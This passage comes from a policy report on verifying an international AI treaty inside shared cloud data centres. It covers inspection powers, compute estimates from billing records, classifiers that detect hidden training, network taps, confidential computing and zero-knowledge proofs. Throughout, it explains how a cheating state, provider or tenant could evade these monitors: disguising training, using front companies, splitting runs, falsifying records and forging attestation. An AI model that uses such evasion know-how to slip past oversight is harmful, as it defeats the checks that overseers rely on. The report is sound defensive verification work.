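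| Penalty for refusal | Daily payments and the possible loss of financial customers | A report that leaves the suspicion unresolved, with political consequences |

The most important difference is what the inspectors are looking for. A provider that learns in May that a team will examine its access controls in June may spend the weeks before the visit repairing them. Financial supervisors would be fairly happy with that, since they wanted better controls. But a company that used those weeks to move a banned training run would have defeated the inspection.

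Under DORA, the overseers issue recommendations within three months of completing an inspection, and the provider then has 60 days to respond. Even a short-term repair may take three to six months. If the overseers and the provider used all their time and the repair began only after the response, it would be finished about eight to eleven months after the inspection. That delay is reasonable for fixing a weak password system, but a large training run could finish in that time.

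A provider under DORA has reason to cooperate because it wants to keep its financial customers and can usually satisfy the overseers by fixing what they find. In a challenge inspection, the suspected tenant may have no reason to help, so the duty to cooperate would have to bind the tenant as well as the provider.

DORA's inspectors work within a common legal order, so a provider that thinks they have gone too far can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision. The governments behind the inspectors are also not usually trying to steal the provider's designs. Article 36, which covers inspections outside the EU, is a better guide to what happens without that common order. It lets either the provider or the local authority keep the inspectors out, and a challenge inspection with those two vetoes would be of little use against a state sheltering a banned run.

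Under Article 35, a provider that refuses an inspection can face daily penalty payments of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is at most about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. Providers don't face these payments for rejecting a recommendation.

The threat to order banks to leave a provider may be less credible than it looks. Authorities designate a provider as critical partly because banks would struggle to replace it, so forcing banks to leave could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. Threatening to close a whole cloud region under a treaty would have the same weakness, since other tenants would suffer most of the damage.

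### What could an AI treaty borrow?

The most useful practice to borrow from financial supervisors may be the routine inspection of controls before anyone has made an accusation. In the invented building, the smallest perimeter depended on the control plane's list of the suspect's machines. An inspectorate could use test accounts and a few agreed entries to examine in advance how the provider creates that list, who can alter it, and whether the log would reveal a change. Inspectors on a later challenge inspection would then have some reason to trust the list, although even a sound system can contain a false name that a customer supplied.

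A treaty could also use DORA's statement of effects on uninvolved customers. The 30 days DORA allows would be far too long during a challenge inspection, so the provider should prepare the statement beforehand and update it regularly. It might identify the network switches that serve a hospital, or the racks that technicians can disconnect without affecting anyone else. Inspectors could then avoid causing an outage without negotiating each step in the data hall. The provider would have to keep the statement secure, because an attacker could also use it to find where to do the most damage.

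The power to seal would need some adapting. Sealing the door of hall B would leave the servers running, but technicians couldn't get in to replace a failed part for any tenant. It would be better to seal only the suspect's racks and halt their reassignment.

Sealing records is more promising. As soon as the inspection request arrived, the provider could copy its assignment records and place the copy under a joint seal. Nobody would have to read it yet. The two sides could spend the next few days arguing about which entries the inspectors may see, without giving the provider a chance to rewrite them.

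Several states that wanted to check the same region could use pooled audits, as banks do. One team could report to all of them, which would spare the tenants repeated visits and might make it harder for one government to use an inspection for spying. The states would have to trust a common team, which is easier for banks because they mostly want to know the same thing about a provider.

Alternative assurance is the DORA provision most relevant to other tenants, because it applies when an inspection would affect other clients' rights. But DORA lets the bank and the provider agree on the substitute, and both want to keep doing business. A state sheltering a banned run, by contrast, could reject every proposal until time ran out. The treaty should list acceptable substitutes in advance, set a deadline of hours for choosing one, and let the inspectors choose if the deadline passes. Negotiators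 could start the list with checks that inspectors can make from outside a rack they have agreed not to open.

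## What can be learned without reading anyone's data?

The simplest check from outside a rack is to look at the provider's existing records about it. A provider has to bill its customers and keep its machines running, so it knows who rented which machines, for how long, and often how hard the machines worked. It can collect this information without opening a customer's files. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that such records can establish what type of job a large computing job is and how much computing it used. Inspectors need to know both when they suspect a banned training run.

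### What the provider already holds

Heim and colleagues sort providers' information into five categories, based on interviews and published privacy policies. The table lists the four that leave out the content of customers' work, and adds how sharing weakens each one.

| Record | What it can tell an inspector | How a shared cloud weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, addresses and payment data | Who rents the machines | One customer may hold several accounts under different names |
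| Billing records of machine types and hours | How many chips a tenant held, and for how long | The tenant may be running work for customers of its own |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Which machines work together, and how steadily | A meter or link that serves many tenants mixes their readings |
| Use of each chip and its memory | Whether the chips are busy, and with what kind of work | Only some providers keep these readings |

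The fifth category is the customer's code, data and settings, which providers normally can't keep or inspect.

Billing records are the hardest for a cheating customer to falsify, because the provider creates them. Giving a false name is easier. A customer can also disguise the power and traffic readings by changing how a job runs, though Heim and colleagues expect this to slow the job down. None of these sources is reliable if the provider is helping to cheat, since it could alter all four.

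Providers also know their own network layout, and they measure how much data enters and leaves each cluster. If two servers have no connection fast enough for training, inspectors can largely rule out that they took part in the same run.

### Type and amount

According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run in 2024 would have had recognizable features: tens of thousands of accelerators running at a fairly constant rate, regular patterns of data exchange between chips, and little data passing to or from the internet. Inference, which means running a finished model, has to send answers to users, and its activity tends to follow their demand. In six interviews, providers said they often already collected such measurements to understand customers' workloads and improve their services.

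Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would be as accurate on a commercial cloud, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

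Their argument about the amount of computing is more reliable because it works even if nobody can tell what the job was. A tenant's chips can do only so much computing in the time it rents them, so no single job on them can exceed that total.

### A worked estimate

The amount of computing is a product of four numbers:

C = N × S × U × T

N is the number of chips, S is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, U is utilization (the share of that peak the chips reach), and T is the time in seconds. Billing records supply N and T, and the manufacturer publishes S. Utilization is harder to determine. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill, and about 50% is common in training.

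In the invented building, the suspect has 50 racks of 72 chips, or 3,600 chips. Suppose each chip is the kind used in NVIDIA's GB200 rack, which can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The suspect has had the chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At full speed, they could have performed 7.0 × 10^25 operations in total.

The table compares this with two limits. The higher, 10^26 operations, was the reporting threshold in a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025. The lower, 3 × 10^25, is invented.

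| Utilization | Operations in 90 days | Above a limit of 3 × 10^25? | Days needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 × 10^25 | No | 643 |
| 34% | 2.4 × 10^25 | No | 378 |
| 50% | 3.5 × 10^25 | Yes | 257 |
| 90% | 6.3 × 10^25 | Yes | 143 |
| 100% | 7.0 × 10^25 | Yes | 129 |

Under the higher limit, the billing records alone would clear the suspect, because these chips could not have reached 10^26 in 90 days at any utilization. Under the lower limit, the result depends on whether utilization was above 43%, which the billing records don't show. This kind of estimate is better at clearing a tenant than at proving a breach, because even a result above the limit shows only that a banned run was possible. The tenant may have used the same computing for many small jobs.

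Peak speed is also uncertain. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles it, and the suspect could then pass 10^26 operations at about 71% utilization. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 in 90 days takes about 60,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips at 34% utilization. Their figures imply a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second per chip, but NVIDIA rates the fastest H100 at about 990 trillion for 16-bit work. At that peak, 38,000 chips would be enough. A treaty should list an agreed peak for each chip and number format. It should also say whether repeated operations count, because training programs often recalculate a result instead of storing it.

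One way around the uncertainty is to ask the suspect to show how it used its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry of how a data center's chips have been used. The operator proves as many entries as it can, then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The suspect's 3,600 chips supplied 7.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. If it could prove that 6 million of them went to lawful inference, the remaining 1.8 million would allow at most 1.6 × 10^25 operations, well under even the lower limit.

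The suspect could cheat by running its lawful work quickly and claiming that it took longer. Baker and colleagues suggest crediting declared work only with the time an efficient operator would need. If the inference needed only 4 million chip-hours, 3.8 million would be unexplained, enough for 3.4 × 10^25 operations at full speed, and the suspect would not be cleared. An honest but inefficient company would also have unexplained chip-hours, so Baker and colleagues propose helping such companies reach the assumed efficiency.

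### Can software recognize training?

Researchers tested this in 2026 against much more determined attempts at disguise than Heim and colleagues had evidence about. The results are encouraging for single chips and small groups of chips.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the test closest to a cloud inspection. It used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, the classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

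The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier against them. In the last round, the cheater had a copy of the inspectors' classifier and trained only when it rated training as unlikely. The existing classifier missed up to 94% of this training. After retraining on similar tricks, it caught 43–87% of the training hidden by a trick it had not seen. It did much better with groups of up to eight chips, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised training, partly because the chips have to exchange data. This is encouraging for inspectors looking for runs on thousands of chips, but the researchers did not test a run of that size.

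The results are reliable only if the readings are genuine. A tenant that controls only its own software can't tamper with readings the provider takes, but a dishonest provider could replace them with readings recorded from an innocent workload. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring the provider would require tamper-resistant hardware.

A separate sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. Using five-second recordings, a classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

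They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The most successful one mixed inference with brief updates to a small add-on to the model. The classifier caught this 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% after they added a rule to look for the short dip in power during a model update. However, this method requires someone to attach the probe and guard it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that doesn't require inspectors to anticipate every disguise. They first record the chip's current while it does the work its operator has declared, and software later flags any current that looks different. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of the suspect's 3,600 chips had a monitor with that false-alarm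 rate, inspectors would receive about 400 false alarms an hour. They could choose to respond only when many monitors raised alarms together, since a large training run has to use many chips at once.

The operator can also spoil the method by secretly training while inspectors make the first recording. In one test, adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level made the software miss one form of hidden training completely, without raising any alarm on the declared work. Inspectors would have to control what the chips do during that recording, which would be hard with a tenant already under suspicion.

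In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify work by its power use if a state were trying to cheat. The newer results suggest it is less difficult than they expected, but do not settle the matter, because a state would have more time and money to develop a disguise than the researchers in the newer studies had.

Recognizing that a tenant is training a model does not by itself reveal a violation, because many cloud customers train models lawfully. Training is suspicious only if the tenant has enough chips to exceed the limit or has declared a different use. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, and that models can now gain abilities from extra computing during inference.

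### What sharing does to the signals

All these three studies measured chips individually. In a shared hall, the easiest place to install a meter is on the supply to the whole building, where it measures all tenants together.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigates what such a meter could detect. In a typical large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. A meter that takes at least two readings a second can follow this rhythm even when the rhythm drifts. In simulations, the method found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. There are no measurements from a real data center yet.

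In most of the simulations, the suspected run used 90% of the computing power behind the meter. The method still worked when that share fell to 20%, the lowest share tested. The suspect in the invented building has 5% of the racks, including 16% of those in hall B and 9% of those in hall D, so its share behind a meter on the building or on either hall would be below the tested range. A meter on the network group that the suspect fills would measure only the suspect's racks. Inspectors would do better to install a few meters at that level than one at the main supply.

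A building meter also can't identify the tenant. If a drug company two halls away is lawfully training a model, its chips produce the same kind of rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish which run produced a signal or how large that run is.

They found one effective way to hide, which is to vary the amount of work in each cycle. The strongest form of this let 13% of simulated runs go undetected for a full day. But in a small-scale test, training an equally good model this way took 93% more computing. A company that tried this would need nearly twice as many chip-hours, so it would stand out more in the billing records.

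Electricity readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation isn't fixed, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). On NVIDIA's A100 chip, it varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. A cheater can do its declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy it saves for hidden work.

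Even when inspectors knew the number format of the declared work, power readings could leave room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of that capacity. Several further checks and assumptions lowered the 1.16 limit to 0.059, but one check requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for finding it is ready to use. For now, counting chips and hours would give inspectors a better upper limit.

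That count will be too low if the suspect also rents chips under another name. Adding the 30 racks rented through a front company would raise its total at 50% utilization from 3.5 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^25 operations. A company can also split a training run among several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that newer training methods, which need less communication between chips, make this much more feasible. Providers might detect a split run from the volume of data leaving their networks and the addresses it goes to, but this will be difficult unless they share information.

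Alternatively, the company could train a model partway with one provider and finish with another, so that neither total reaches the limit. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording how fast each customer computes as well as its total. A customer computing fast enough to reach the limit within a few months would attract attention even if it left after one month.

### Checking the records against the hall

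The inspected state also has authority over the provider and could order it to change its records. Inspectors therefore need evidence that would be hard to change in the same way.

Inspectors can start by comparing the chip-hours the building could supply with those in the records. Its 72,000 chips could supply about 156 million chip-hours in 90 days, so if the records account for only 150 million, the provider has to explain the other 6 million. Inspectors can also check the serial numbers in a random sample of racks against the inventory.

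A provider can falsify a record that still adds up by describing the suspect's racks as spare. Power readings can help detect this, because inspectors only need to tell busy chips from idle ones. An A100 draws about 370 watts when fully busy, and Kimpson and colleagues measured 63–96 watts when it was idle. If a rack listed as spare draws several times its idle power, it is in use. Baker and colleagues advise inspectors to also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and to compare the power readings with the cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off.

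If the provider instead falsely records the suspect's racks as belonging to another customer, such as a bank, the bank's bills will not match the record. An honest tenant would have no reason to support the false record, and the inspected state may have no power over a bank with its headquarters abroad. The bank's auditor could confirm only the number of chip-hours the bank paid for, so inspectors wouldn't need to see the bills.

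Cables can help expose a front company. Chips that exchange large amounts of data are probably working on the same job, as Heim and colleagues point out, even if nobody can tell what the job is. If the suspect's 50 racks and the front company's 30 exchange as much data as racks within a single training run do, inspectors should count all 80 together until the two customers explain why. Inspectors can trace the cables to check the provider's network diagram, and add up the links' capacity to see how much data could have passed between the two groups.

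A physical count shows what is in the hall on the day of the visit, but inspectors may suspect cheating over the past three months. For earlier dates, they need records made for other purposes. For example, if a technician replaced a failed chip in rack 412 in October, the repair ticket may identify the customer whose job had stopped. To falsify the record of which customer was assigned that rack, a provider would then have to find and change the ticket too. It could do that, but each extra record gives it another chance to make a mistake and involves another employee who might talk.

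### A register without names

Most of these checks would still work if codes replaced the tenants' names, as suggested earlier for managed access. An invented extract from such a register, with the suspect's own code identified, might look like this:

| Code | Racks | Chip-hours in 90 days | Heavy traffic with |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-07 (the suspect) | 50 | 7.8 million | T-19 |
| T-19 | 30 | 4.7 million | T-07 |
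| T-23 | 24 | 3.7 million | None |
| All tenants with 10 racks or fewer | 180 | 28 million | None |

Inspectors would want to know more about T-19 and could ask for its name and payment details, while T-23 would remain anonymous. The register can combine the small tenants because a tenant with 10 racks could not exceed the lower limit in 90 days, even if it computed in 8-bit numbers. Their racks still have to appear in the total, and the provider has to report any heavy traffic between them, in case several of them are the same customer.

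The customer codes should be random. If the provider made each code by applying a standard hash function to the customer's name, an inspector could hash a list of well-known companies and look for matches. The provider would keep the list that links codes to names, and could deposit a cryptographic commitment to it before the inspectors arrived. This would prevent the provider from later linking T-19 to a less suspicious customer.

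Even with random codes, usage patterns can identify a tenant, as with the stock exchange and its operating hours. Public information can too. If a company has announced that it rents 24 racks in the region, anyone can guess that it is T-23. Heim and colleagues warn that some technical readings could even expose details of a customer's data.

The provider can reduce this risk by giving less detail. A 90-day total is enough for the compute estimate and hides the operating hours. The provider could also round rack numbers for tenants that are far below the limit. Inspectors may need second-by-second readings to recognize training, but only for the suspect and any tenant connected to it. On-site software could analyze those readings and report only the result.

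Deciding whether a tenant should have the same code everywhere is harder. If each region used new codes, inspectors would not notice that a company had spread one run over five regions. With permanent codes, a requesting state could combine several inspections into a detailed picture of a ministry's computing, and a single leak of the name behind the code would link all of it to the ministry. One compromise is to use new codes for each inspection and let a small international staff hold the lists that connect them. That staff could add up each customer's chips across regions and providers, and tell inspectors only about totals above the limit. Its lists of cloud customers would be extremely valuable, so they would need strong protection.

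## Could a workload be checked without revealing it or its neighbours?

The provider's records can show that the suspect held 3,600 chips for 90 days, and power readings may indicate that it used them to train a model. Neither can show which model the suspect trained, or whether its account of the work is true. To find out, someone has to compare that account with the data that passed through the chips, which may include trade secrets and customers' messages.

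In June 2026, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed using computers inside the data center to check workloads. Cankaya's working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, assumes that the prover, which owns and operates the machines, may be a government hiding banned work with the help of all its companies. It also assumes that the verifier may be a rival government that wants to steal the prover's models and code.

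### From the cable to the verdict

The scheme records all the traffic first and checks a small part of it later.

1. Network taps sit on the links between a monitored group of AI servers and everything outside it. A simple, fixed circuit in each tap computes a hash of each batch of data, without working out what the batch contains.
2. Only the hashes leave the site, and both sides store them as cryptographic commitments to the data.
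3. The prover keeps the data itself, or the means to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest, an index of what each series of hashes represents.
4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends the list over a one-way link into an auditing environment, an isolated set of computers on the prover's site.
5. The prover feeds in the matching data, along with the model and settings needed to repeat the work.
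6. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation, and test whether the rules allowed it.
7. The computers compare their verdicts, and a result comes out only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as the list of hashes the verifier chose.

Suppose the suspect says it uses its racks only to answer customers' questions with an approved model. The verifier picks a hash from October, and the suspect supplies the question, the answer and the model. If the auditing computers run the model on the same question and get exactly the same answer, the declared work explains that piece of traffic. If the racks had been sending out parts of a secretly trained model, the approved model would not reproduce the data. The verifier never reads the question or the answer.

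As with the racks, a modest random sample is enough. According to Cankaya, 3,000 checks that found no false records would give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data center is.

A check can fail in three ways. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers disagree, they output nothing and the two sides have to investigate.

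### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Each side fears that the other's chips have hidden functions, and inspecting the chips can't rule this out. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

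In this scheme, each side relies on its own computers, and the only parts both sides must trust do no computing. One is the optical splitter, which uses fused glass fibers to divide a light signal into identical copies. Either side can examine the splitter under a microscope.

Splitters let the prover monitor the verifier's equipment. Whenever a tap sends a hash, the prover receives a copy and compares it with its own calculation. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light, so the prover's equipment retransmits the signal as new light with randomized timing. A second splitter gives the verifier a copy of the new signal, which the verifier uses to confirm that the prover didn't alter the hash.

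The auditing environment needs at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should come from different suppliers, so that one flaw can't affect them all. Together they might fill as few as three racks. Within each set, a small, simple computer gives the inputs to a fast AI chip and compares the result with the prover's claim. The chip never receives that claim, so a sabotaged chip can't copy the expected answer.

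One small leak remains. The verifier could program its computer to give a wrong verdict whenever the model has some secret feature. The verdicts would then disagree and no result would be released, but the verifier would learn from the missing result that the model has the feature. Each such fault leaks one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 20 answers are enough to pick one item from a list of a million. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a maximum rate of faults, beyond which the two sides investigate. The limit would have to be low, because even a single fault in 1,000 checks could convey about ten bits if the verifier's computer were programmed to select which check to spoil.

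### Can a computer repeat the work exactly?

AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That can change one word of a model's answer, and then every word after it. To repeat the work exactly, the auditing computers need the exact weights and a record of the chip model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya notes that only the last of these changes from moment to moment during inference, and has demonstrated exact reruns on a small, 4-billion-parameter model.

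One of the critics who commented on the LessWrong forum version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, argued that a single irregular component in the software would make exact reruns impossible. The critic also argued that companies would move serious work off the monitored machines to avoid the restrictions. Cankaya replied that widely used inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training.

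The essay *If you can't trust then verify*, which Cankaya reviewed before publication, gives one reason training is harder to check. Rerunning part of a training run could mean taking over the whole data center and restarting from the last saved copy of the model. The scheme is therefore much better suited to a suspect who claims to be doing only inference than to one who admits training a model but says it was below the limit.

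Another commenter raised the problem of false alarms. Cankaya would use AI software to judge whether a piece of work broke the rules, and such software makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one check in 1,000, then 3,000 checks a day would produce about three false alarms daily, and one more alarm caused by a cheater might not stand out. Cankaya's paper acknowledges that a mismatch doesn't show what caused it, and leaves negotiators to decide how to investigate. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer could examine the data, or that a team could visit the site. In a shared cloud, a visiting team could see data the scheme was meant to hide from them.

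### Other tenants on the same cable

A tap on a shared link records every tenant's traffic. Hashes of that traffic don't reveal its contents, but the prover has to produce the data behind any hash the verifier challenges. The tap divides the traffic into batches without regard to file boundaries, so the verifier may have to challenge a long interval to be sure of getting a complete file. If a link carries 100 gigabits per second and 5% of the traffic is the suspect's, a ten-second interval contains 125 gigabytes, of which about 119 belong to other tenants.

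The verifier's computers would process all of that data inside the auditing environment, and the isolation is meant to keep it there. But a bank might still refuse to let a foreign government's computers handle its customers' payments, and Cankaya admits that a leak of even a few bits to the verifier could matter.

The manifest can narrow the challenge. For example, it might label hashes 1,000 to 1,400 as an answer from the suspect's model and hashes 1,401 to 9,000 as another tenant's. The verifier can then challenge only the first series, and the auditing computers can confirm its label. But they can't confirm the labels of anything they haven't opened. If the provider has labeled some of the suspect's traffic as the bank's, the verifier would have to challenge the bank's traffic to find out.

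As a compromise, the tap could hash the network addresses separately from the contents. The auditing computers could then check which servers had sent the bank's supposed traffic without receiving the traffic itself. Since the provider assigns the addresses, inspectors would also need to match them to physical servers. Hashing the addresses separately would make the tap more complicated, and Cankaya wants it to be as simple as possible because an attacker could exploit any added function.

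The size of the monitored unit matters more, and Cankaya leaves it to the two sides to negotiate. In the invented building, a tap on the main line would record all 40 tenants, while taps around the three network groups would record only five. Taps on each of the suspect's 50 racks would record only the suspect but would cost more.

Small units work well for inference because a finished model can run inside one and exchange only questions and answers with the outside. Cankaya suggests units of a few hundred chips, or about three to five of the invented building's racks. During training, the chips exchange so much data that the unit may have to be as large as the run, or the taps must handle much faster links. The suspect's racks are in two halls, so a unit around the whole run would need to include the connections between the halls, which other tenants may share.

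### Data the provider can't read

Cankaya's prover can produce the data behind every hash because it owns the machines and knows what they are doing. A cloud provider can store its tenants' traffic, although a link that averages 10 gigabits per second carries nearly 10 petabytes in 90 days. But the provider often can't read this traffic, because tenants encrypt it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists encrypted workload data among the obstacles to network taps. If the suspect uses confidential computing, the provider can't read the data inside the servers either.

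The provider could answer a challenge with encrypted data that matched the hash, but the auditing computers could not use it without the keys, model, code and settings, which only the suspected customer has. That customer would therefore have to cooperate, and national law would have to require this and treat a refusal as a failed check. Web encryption normally uses a new key for each connection and then discards it, so the customer would have to start saving its keys before anyone suspected it.

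The same encryption protects the other tenants. If the bank's traffic is in a challenged interval, it can enter the auditing environment in encrypted form, and the bank can keep its keys. Inspectors would need the bank's help only if they thought some of this traffic was really the suspect's. Even then, the bank could start by confirming how much data it had sent at that time.

The suspect's own customers have less protection. If a hospital sends questions to the suspect's model, the suspect can decrypt them and might have to supply them for an audit. A treaty should require AI companies to warn customers of this in advance.

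### Confidential computing and attestation

Chips could provide the evidence instead, through confidential computing and attestation. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, explains how the two work together. The chip isolates a workload and encrypts its memory with a key that the provider's software can't reach. When the workload starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a private key built into the hardware. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A remote inspector can then compare the signed hash with the hash of software that experts have already reviewed.

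Remote attestation can prove that a particular program started on a genuine chip with particular settings. If the program runs only approved models and keeps a log of the computing it uses, inspectors could check compliance without seeing any customer's data.

The proof doesn't show that the software follows the rules, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. The proof also describes the program only as it was at startup. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and emphasized that the hash had left out settings that could change what the software did.

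Attestation covers one virtual machine and not the whole server, which is a more serious gap for a treaty. The provider could start a second, hidden virtual machine beside the approved one, and neither would have information about the other. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days. The invented building has 72,000 faster chips, and 1% of those could reach the limit in less than a week at full speed.

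Inspectors could look for such hidden work by filling the servers' memory with random data and asking for parts of it back. Correct answers would show that the memory had no room for anything else. According to Cankaya, this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. It also interrupts the servers' work, so inspectors should use it only on servers that only the suspect uses.

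Rival states also have reason to distrust the signatures, because the inspected state has physical access to the chips and could try to extract their keys by reading the signals between processor and memory. Gloria Z considers this fairly easy for a government. With a stolen key, the state could forge reports about software that never ran.

The manufacturers are another weak point. The certificates come from a few companies, mainly AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, and anyone who controls their certification keys can produce a valid report for a chip that doesn't exist. All three are American, so China would have little reason to accept such reports about a data center in the United States. Ruiloba Portilla notes that manufacturers also can't repair hardware flaws after making the chips.

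Confidential computing is nevertheless the most commercially mature of these techniques. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model this way and publishes which versions of the model and software it approves. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have used similar designs in their products.

Most large AI services still don't offer confidential inference. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) reported that Google's and Amazon's clouds had suitable hardware but did not extend the protection to their main AI model services. It also found no documentation of confidential inference from OpenAI or Anthropic, although Anthropic had published a technical approach. It rated the technique "near-term" and judged that, if required to use it, companies could comply within two to three years.

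### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that a committed model produced a certain answer to a certain question. The suspect would generate the proof on its own machines, so the verifier's computers would never handle the model or anyone's data, and the auditing environment would be unnecessary.

Cost has been the obstacle, but proofs about finished models have become much cheaper. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported an equivalent proof for a model with 32 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens, which took 92.5 seconds on one newer chip and cost about six cents. Across *Sable*'s tests, making a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running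 the model.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them could reveal a secret model's weights, so they suit only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. It works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters and processes about 111 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100 chip. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, but *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of full replies.

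These systems can't simply be applied to a workload already running in a cloud. A proof needs exact results, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. In one test, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. The proofs would describe a company's real work only if it served customers with the whole-number version.

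Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. Generating a proof for a 512-token sample took 16 seconds with the smallest model and 131 seconds with the largest. A large training run processes trillions of tokens, so a verifier could check only a tiny fraction of it this way.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design for much larger runs. Before training starts, the company commits to its code, data and initial weights. During the run, it commits to intermediate results, while taps produce commitments to the traffic between servers. An auditor can then choose a step, which the company reruns on its ordinary chips. The company makes a zero-knowledge proof that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the earlier commitments.

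They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the run exactly repeatable, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. The company would also have to keep recent copies of its model. For a model with 405 billion parameters, copies from 100 steps would take up 81 terabytes. The design leaves out many of the most advanced systems because it does not yet cover training across several data centers, reinforcement learning, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token.

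Even a perfect proof covers only the work the suspect has declared. Inspectors would still need taps, or a full count of chip-hours, to learn whether the chips had done anything else.

Cankaya has since called the June version of the working paper outdated, partly because it underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would be practical. Cankaya also sees promise in ways of recording evidence that are less invasive than taps. Such methods would be especially helpful in a shared cloud if they avoided recording other tenants' traffic.

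### What exists in late 2026

| Technique | State of development | What must be in place before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and an auditing environment | A design, with some of the parts available | Taps, stored traffic, saved keys and settings |
| Confidential computing | On sale, but missing from most large AI services | Suitable chips, reviewed software, and a workload started in this mode |
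| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Working systems for large models | A committed model that uses whole-number arithmetic |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a design for larger runs | Commitments to the code, data and initial weights, and in the larger design also taps |

The taps need the most engineering. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that hashes traffic and removes hidden messages from its timing and packet headers. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya's target for the complete system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built one to measure. It is also still unclear whether optical splitters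 will work reliably on the fastest links.

The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting in May on confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, rerunning and related methods.

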